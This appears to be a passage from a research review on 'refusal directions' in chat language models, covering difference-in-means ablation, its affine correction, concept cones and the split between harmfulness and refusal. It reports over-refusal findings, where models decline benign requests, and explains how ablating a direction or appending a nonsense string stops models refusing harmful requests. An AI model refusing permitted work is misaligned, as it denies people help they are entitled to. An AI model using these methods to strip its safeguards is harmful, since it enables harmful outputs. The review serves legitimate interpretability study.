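In the example, ablation leaves harmless prompts alone only because their average happens to be zero along r̂. Suppose instead that the harmless average is (3, 1) and the harmful average is (7, 1). The vector r is still (4, 0), but ablation now moves both averages to (0, 1), which is typical of neither group.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct this by putting back the part of the harmless average m that lies along r̂:

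x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x) + r̂(r̂ · m)

Both averages now move to (3, 1), the harmless average. The same idea gives a scale for how much refusal an activation expresses:

α = r · (x − m) / (r · r)

α is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful one. The constant term involving m makes α an affine function of x rather than a strictly linear one. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about ablation in general. They prefer to replace activations with their average because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

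Marshall and colleagues tried plain ablation on an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and the model produced nonsense. With the correction, it wrote coherent text and still did not refuse. Plain ablation presumably worked for Arditi and co-authors because the harmless average in their models was close enough to zero along r̂.

The affine account is compatible with the definitions of Park and colleagues, which concern differences between vectors and so do not depend on where zero lies. But under the affine account, measuring how strongly an activation expresses refusal requires a reference point as well as a direction.

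### What the direction might represent

Arditi and co-authors call their paper "more of an existence proof" for such a direction than a careful study of how best to find it. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or might not match any simple concept. Their prompts cannot settle this because harmfulness and refusal almost always occurred together. The training instructions differed in harmfulness, and for validation and testing the researchers discarded harmful instructions that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse.

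Evidence from base models favours harmfulness. These models, which have not yet been trained into chat models, do not refuse harmful requests by default. Yet in all four base models that Arditi and co-authors examined, activations on harmful instructions were much more similar to the chat model's r than activations on harmless instructions were. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing direction. Since these base models were not refusing, the direction probably represented something else in them, such as the harmful content of the request. The odd excuses from Gemma 7B also suggest that r represents harmfulness, although chat models often mention harm when they refuse.

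Another experiment seems to favour the view that r represents refusal rather than harmfulness. Arditi and co-authors studied a nonsense string that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when appended to a harmful instruction. The string reduced the activations' similarity to r to about the level seen for harmless instructions, even though the request was just as harmful. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high. By contrast, the harmfulness vector of Zou and colleagues still detected harmful instructions after rewordings that made the model comply.

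But the string also made the eight attention heads that contributed most to r attend less to the instruction. The final tokens may therefore have received less information about the harm. If so, a harmfulness direction would have shown the same drop. With only one model and one string, the experiment cannot distinguish a refusal direction from a harmfulness direction.

### The three senses of linearity

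The evidence for a linear representation is strong in the intervention sense. In each of 13 models, a single vector could be used to suppress or induce refusal, with small side effects except on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a feature can be read linearly from an activation, which they call formation, from whether later computation uses it. Ablation provides direct evidence about use, which a probe cannot establish.

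Success does not mean that r̂ is exactly the direction that the later layers use. Suppose they respond to a direction u whose cosine similarity with r̂ is 0.8. If an activation has length a and points along u, ablating r̂ reduces its component along u to a(1 − 0.8²) = 0.36a. This removes 64% of the signal, which could be enough to prevent refusal.

The similarity of an activation to r separates harmful from harmless instructions, which is some evidence for linear representation in the measurement sense. But such separation is easy to achieve when the two sets of prompts use different words, as the word-counting classifier in AxBench showed. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation can be tested only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. Of these, the refusal experiment specifies the feature least well, because it is unclear what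 r measures.

The experiment does not directly test the subspace sense. A direct test would use counterfactual pairs, such as two requests that differ only in whether the model refuses them, and check whether the differences between their representations are parallel across pairs. Arditi and co-authors instead compared the averages of two unpaired sets of instructions. Averaging hides any scatter in the differences, as it also does in contrastive activation addition. For example, the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) average to (4, 0), although their cosine similarity is only 0.28.

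Using more prompts makes the average more stable but does not solve this problem. Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples and got nearly identical vectors (cosine similarities above 0.99), even though the individual differences were scattered for some behaviours.

Maskey and colleagues came closest to a subspace test. They computed a separate direction for refusals of harmful requests in each of several tasks, such as rephrasing or continuing a text, and measured how much of this set of directions a single direction could capture. It captured 79.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, 78.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and 73.5% in Gemma-3-4B, where perfectly parallel directions would give 100%. This is encouraging for the subspace sense, but each task's direction is itself an average, so it too may mask differences between prompts.

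### Assumptions behind "a single direction"

Ablation also relies on the ordinary inner product. A more general way to remove r from an activation is

x′ = x − r (w · x) / (w · r)

where w is the vector that reads the concept. Directional ablation sets w equal to r, and so assumes that the same vector serves for reading and writing. Park and colleagues showed that a concept's two vectors can differ, and the choice affects the result. With r = (4, 0), ablation changes (4, 1) to (0, 1), but reading with w = (1, −1) would change it to (1, 1). The small side effects suggest that the ordinary inner product is a workable choice in these models, but they do not show that it is the right one.

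Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that Arditi and co-authors use r in two different ways. Adding r to the model's activations treats it as a displacement with a length and a sign, so doubling r gives a stronger push and reversing it pushes the other way. Ablation depends only on the line through r, so doubling or reversing r changes nothing. Yao and colleagues accept that both operations are valid and work, but they argue that neither use establishes that there is a single refusal direction.

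The objection is fair because ablation and addition support different claims. Ablation indicates that refusal depends on an activation's position along a line, without establishing which way along it leads to refusal or how far the activation must move. Addition shows that one particular push causes refusal, but the model may not normally rely on the line. To connect the two claims, we would need to show that position along the line determines how likely the model is to refuse.

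The α scale of Marshall and colleagues makes this testable, since adding r raises α by 1 and corrected ablation sets it to 0. They set α to a range of values in Llama-3 8B and measured the probability of refusal on harmful and harmless prompts. If α alone determined refusal, the probability would have been the same for both kinds of prompt at every value of α. The two probabilities were close only when α was somewhat below 0 or above 1. They suggest that r may be slightly wrong, or that ablation may not fully erase the concept. A more sophisticated method of linear erasure did not help in their preliminary tests, and they leave open whether refusal can be erased linearly.

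## Evidence that refusal involves more than one direction

Marshall and colleagues found that an activation's position along one line does not fully determine whether a model refuses. Later studies have looked for other factors, some by searching for further directions that control refusal and others by comparing refusals with different causes.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding more of a refusal direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

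They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every non-negative combination of a few orthogonal vectors b₁ to b_N, apart from zero:

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

Combinations of two perpendicular refusal directions with non-negative coefficients fill a quarter of a plane, and combinations of three fill the space inside the corner of a box. The coefficients cannot be negative because adding one refusal direction and subtracting another might have no net effect.

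Wollschläger and colleagues tested cones by sampling 256 directions from each and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, this decline was steep at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). Inducing refusal was easier than preventing it, and nearly all directions could induce it even in the larger cones.

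### What a cone does and does not prove

A toy model illustrates why these results are compatible with a model that reads refusal from a single direction. Suppose that an activation has two entries, a and b, and that the model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.5. A harmful prompt gives (1, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 0). If we ablate the unit vector (cos θ, sin θ) on the harmful prompt, the new sum is

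a′ + b′ = 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

Ablating any direction in the positive quadrant (θ from 0 to 90 degrees) reduces the sum to at most 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding a vector of length 2 along any of these directions to the harmless prompt raises the sum to at least 2, so the model refuses. The whole quadrant is therefore a two-dimensional cone of directions that "mediate" refusal, although refusal depends on only one linear quantity, a + b. Ablating the direction of (1, −1), which is outside the quadrant, leaves the sum at 2.

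The same construction works in five dimensions. If the model refuses when the sum of five entries exceeds 4.5, and a harmful prompt sets each entry to 1, ablating any direction with non-negative entries leaves a sum of at most 4, which is below the threshold.

In the toy model, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can each be used to suppress and induce refusal equally well, although the direction the model reads is (1, 1). Success with one direction therefore does not show that it is unique, and a cone alone does not refute a single linear readout.

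### Directions that interact and directions that do not

Wollschläger and colleagues also examined how refusal directions affect one another. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means vector r, then measured how similar the activations on 128 harmful instructions were to each direction. Ablating either direction reduced the similarity to the other in later layers. The toy model captures this less well, because removing a leaves b at 1 and there are no later layers in which b could change. In a real network, a layer can read from one direction and write to another, so orthogonal directions can still depend on each other.

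This led Wollschläger and colleagues to a stricter criterion. Two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that were nearly independent of r and of one another. Each suppressed refusal more than a random vector did, though the effect weakened as they searched for more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, but combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

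The toy model has only one layer, so it cannot reproduce independence that persists through a whole network. It also shows no gain from combining directions, because ablating one already prevents refusal, but a stronger prompt would show this gain. Starting from (2, 2), ablating (1, 0) leaves a sum of 2, so the toy model still refuses, while ablating both axes leaves 0. The independent directions are thus good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but a language model could still add those inputs into one quantity that determines whether it refuses.

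Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions on the same target replies, which they had generated by intervening on r. They acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals for different reasons

All of these directions concern refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some concern safety, such as refusals to write hate speech or help with crimes. Four have little to do with harm. In these, the model declines because the request is incomplete, has no determinate answer, assumes the model has a body, or needs an ability the model lacks, such as hearing audio. For each kind, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts the model should not simply answer and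 32 benign ones.

In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 between one set of safety refusals and refusals of incomplete requests. Sampling error explains little of this variation, since vectors computed from different prompts of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95.

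Yet adding any of the vectors had much the same effect. At a high strength, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. The vectors could differ little at that strength, because the model was refusing nearly everything. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 38% of benign prompts with the vector for incomplete requests and 82% with the vector for professional advice. The paper notes such differences but finds that the trade-off between correct refusal and over-refusal follows a similar curve for every vector, though the safety vectors move along it faster as the strength increases.

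The vectors differed more in the reasons for refusal they produced. All of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI with the vector for requests that assume a body, while 88% cited safety or ethics with the vector for crime. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the vector for requests that assume a body most often produced refusals that cited safety.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. The researchers ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts and tested the models on prompts that Gemma normally refuses. Gemma stopped refusing requests involving hate speech or crime but still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety prompts, so more than half of its non-safety refusals depended on the safety direction. The other two models refused 28% to 49% of prompts in most non-safety categories, but only 11% and 15% of incomplete requests. Their figures are harder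 to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find what the 11 kinds of refusal have in common. These autoencoders break activations down into dictionary vectors, called features. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Any two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features in the layers examined. The paper also counts nearly 900 features common to all 11 kinds, which is impossible if some pairs share as few as 731. Some of the overlap may come from comparing most kinds with benign prompts from the same pool. Other features were specific to a few kinds, such as a feature for requests to transcribe audio.

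A shared component would explain how quite different vectors can have similar effects. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, but adding either one raises the first entry by 1. If the first entry determines whether the model refuses, the other two could determine what reason it gives.

### Causal and representational linearity

Maskey and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, such as declining to translate a sentence because of its sensitive wording. They call refusal *causally linear* if ablating one direction meaningfully changes behaviour, and *representationally linear* if one direction summarises the data well. The toy model is causally linear along every direction in its quadrant, so causal linearity alone cannot identify the direction that a model reads.

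In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions for different tasks. For over-refusals, in which the model refuses harmless requests, the best single direction captured only 46.9%, because the directions varied more between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Activations on over-refused prompts also needed more dimensions to account for 80% of their variance. That measure is less informative, because some of the variance comes from differences in the prompts rather than in how the model refuses them.

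Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is not linear in either sense, but their argument against causal linearity is the weaker one. In a separate test, ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25% and correct refusals from 65% to 20%. They count this as a failure because the intervention removed more correct refusals than over-refusals. But over-refusals fell by more than half, even though the researchers had not fitted the direction to them. The test shows that this direction affects both kinds of refusal, but it does not show that over-refusal has no direction of its own.

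The representational difference was also much smaller in other models. A single direction captured 74.6% of the over-refusal directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B, only 4.3 and 6.2 percentage points less than for harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues therefore consider the over-refusal result established only in Llama.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Over-refusals also help clarify what the original refusal direction represents, because they separate refusal from harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmless instructions that models refused and harmful instructions that they accepted. Arditi and co-authors had largely excluded such cases.

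Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, so harmful instructions that the model went on to accept were close to harmful ones it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction, activations clustered by whether the model went on to refuse, so the accepted harmful instructions were close to harmless ones it accepted. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

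Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show which concept each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, such as a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

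In a comment on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes its function, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. If so, it would push the answer towards "No" whether or not the model judged the instruction harmful, which would make the result for harmless instructions hard to interpret. Harmful instructions are a better test, and on these Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a direction for harmfulness should do.

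Arditi and co-authors took r from the tokens after the instruction, so on this evidence r mainly represents refusal, or the words that express it. That fits their experiment with the nonsense string but fits less well with the base models, in which activations on harmful instructions already resemble r. The vector may therefore represent both harmfulness and refusal.

The direction r may also contain something other than refusal. Ablating r lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, but ablating the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised for refusal lowered it less in all seven models. In Llama 3 8B, ablating r reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 48.7%, while ablating the optimised direction reduced it only to 51.0%. At least part of the drop therefore comes from r itself and not from suppressing refusal.

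### How far the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement about how many directions there are probably comes from the choice of prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, another asks for something unsafe, and the remaining two are similar requests that the model should answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were much more alike than those in most of the comparisons between unmatched prompts:

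| Study | Directions compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Safety and lack of knowledge, matched prompts | Six models | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Safety and four non-safety kinds, same dataset | Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Safety and the same four kinds, different datasets | Gemma 2 9B | 0.13 to 0.31 |
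| Maskey and colleagues | Refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.67, 0.90 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Refusals of harmful and of benign prompts | Gemma 2 9B | About 0.1 |

The four non-safety kinds of refusal in the table come from one dataset. Their vectors are fairly similar to the safety refusal vector from that dataset, but quite different from the safety refusal vector from another dataset. The low similarities are therefore partly due to differences between the datasets. Son and colleagues report similarity at the layer where the two directions were most alike, which makes their figures relatively high, but those figures also suggest a large shared component.

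They also found that the part that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal emerges mainly in the final layers, and that adding it changes the reason the model gives. They call this "commit-then-specify", which fits well with the idea of a shared core plus more specific features. Their prompts are close to the counterfactual pairs needed for a direct test of the subspace sense of linearity. However, they averaged the differences before comparing them, so they did not test whether the individual differences are parallel.

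The results on over-refusal are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues report that activations at the end of the prompt reflect refusal whether or not the prompt is harmful. If so, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts should have similar directions there. The similarities that Maskey and colleagues found are broadly consistent with this, but the similarity of about 0.1 in Gemma 2 9B is not. It is unclear which result is typical, because the studies used different models and prompts, and the direction for refusing harmless prompts in Gemma was less stable than the one for refusing harmful prompts.

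The studies agree that several directions can control refusal, but they don't establish whether the model eventually combines those directions into one quantity, as the toy model does. A direct test would raise an activation along one refusal direction and lower it along another by amounts that should cancel, then check whether the probability of refusal stays the same across different combinations of amounts. None of the studies reports this test.
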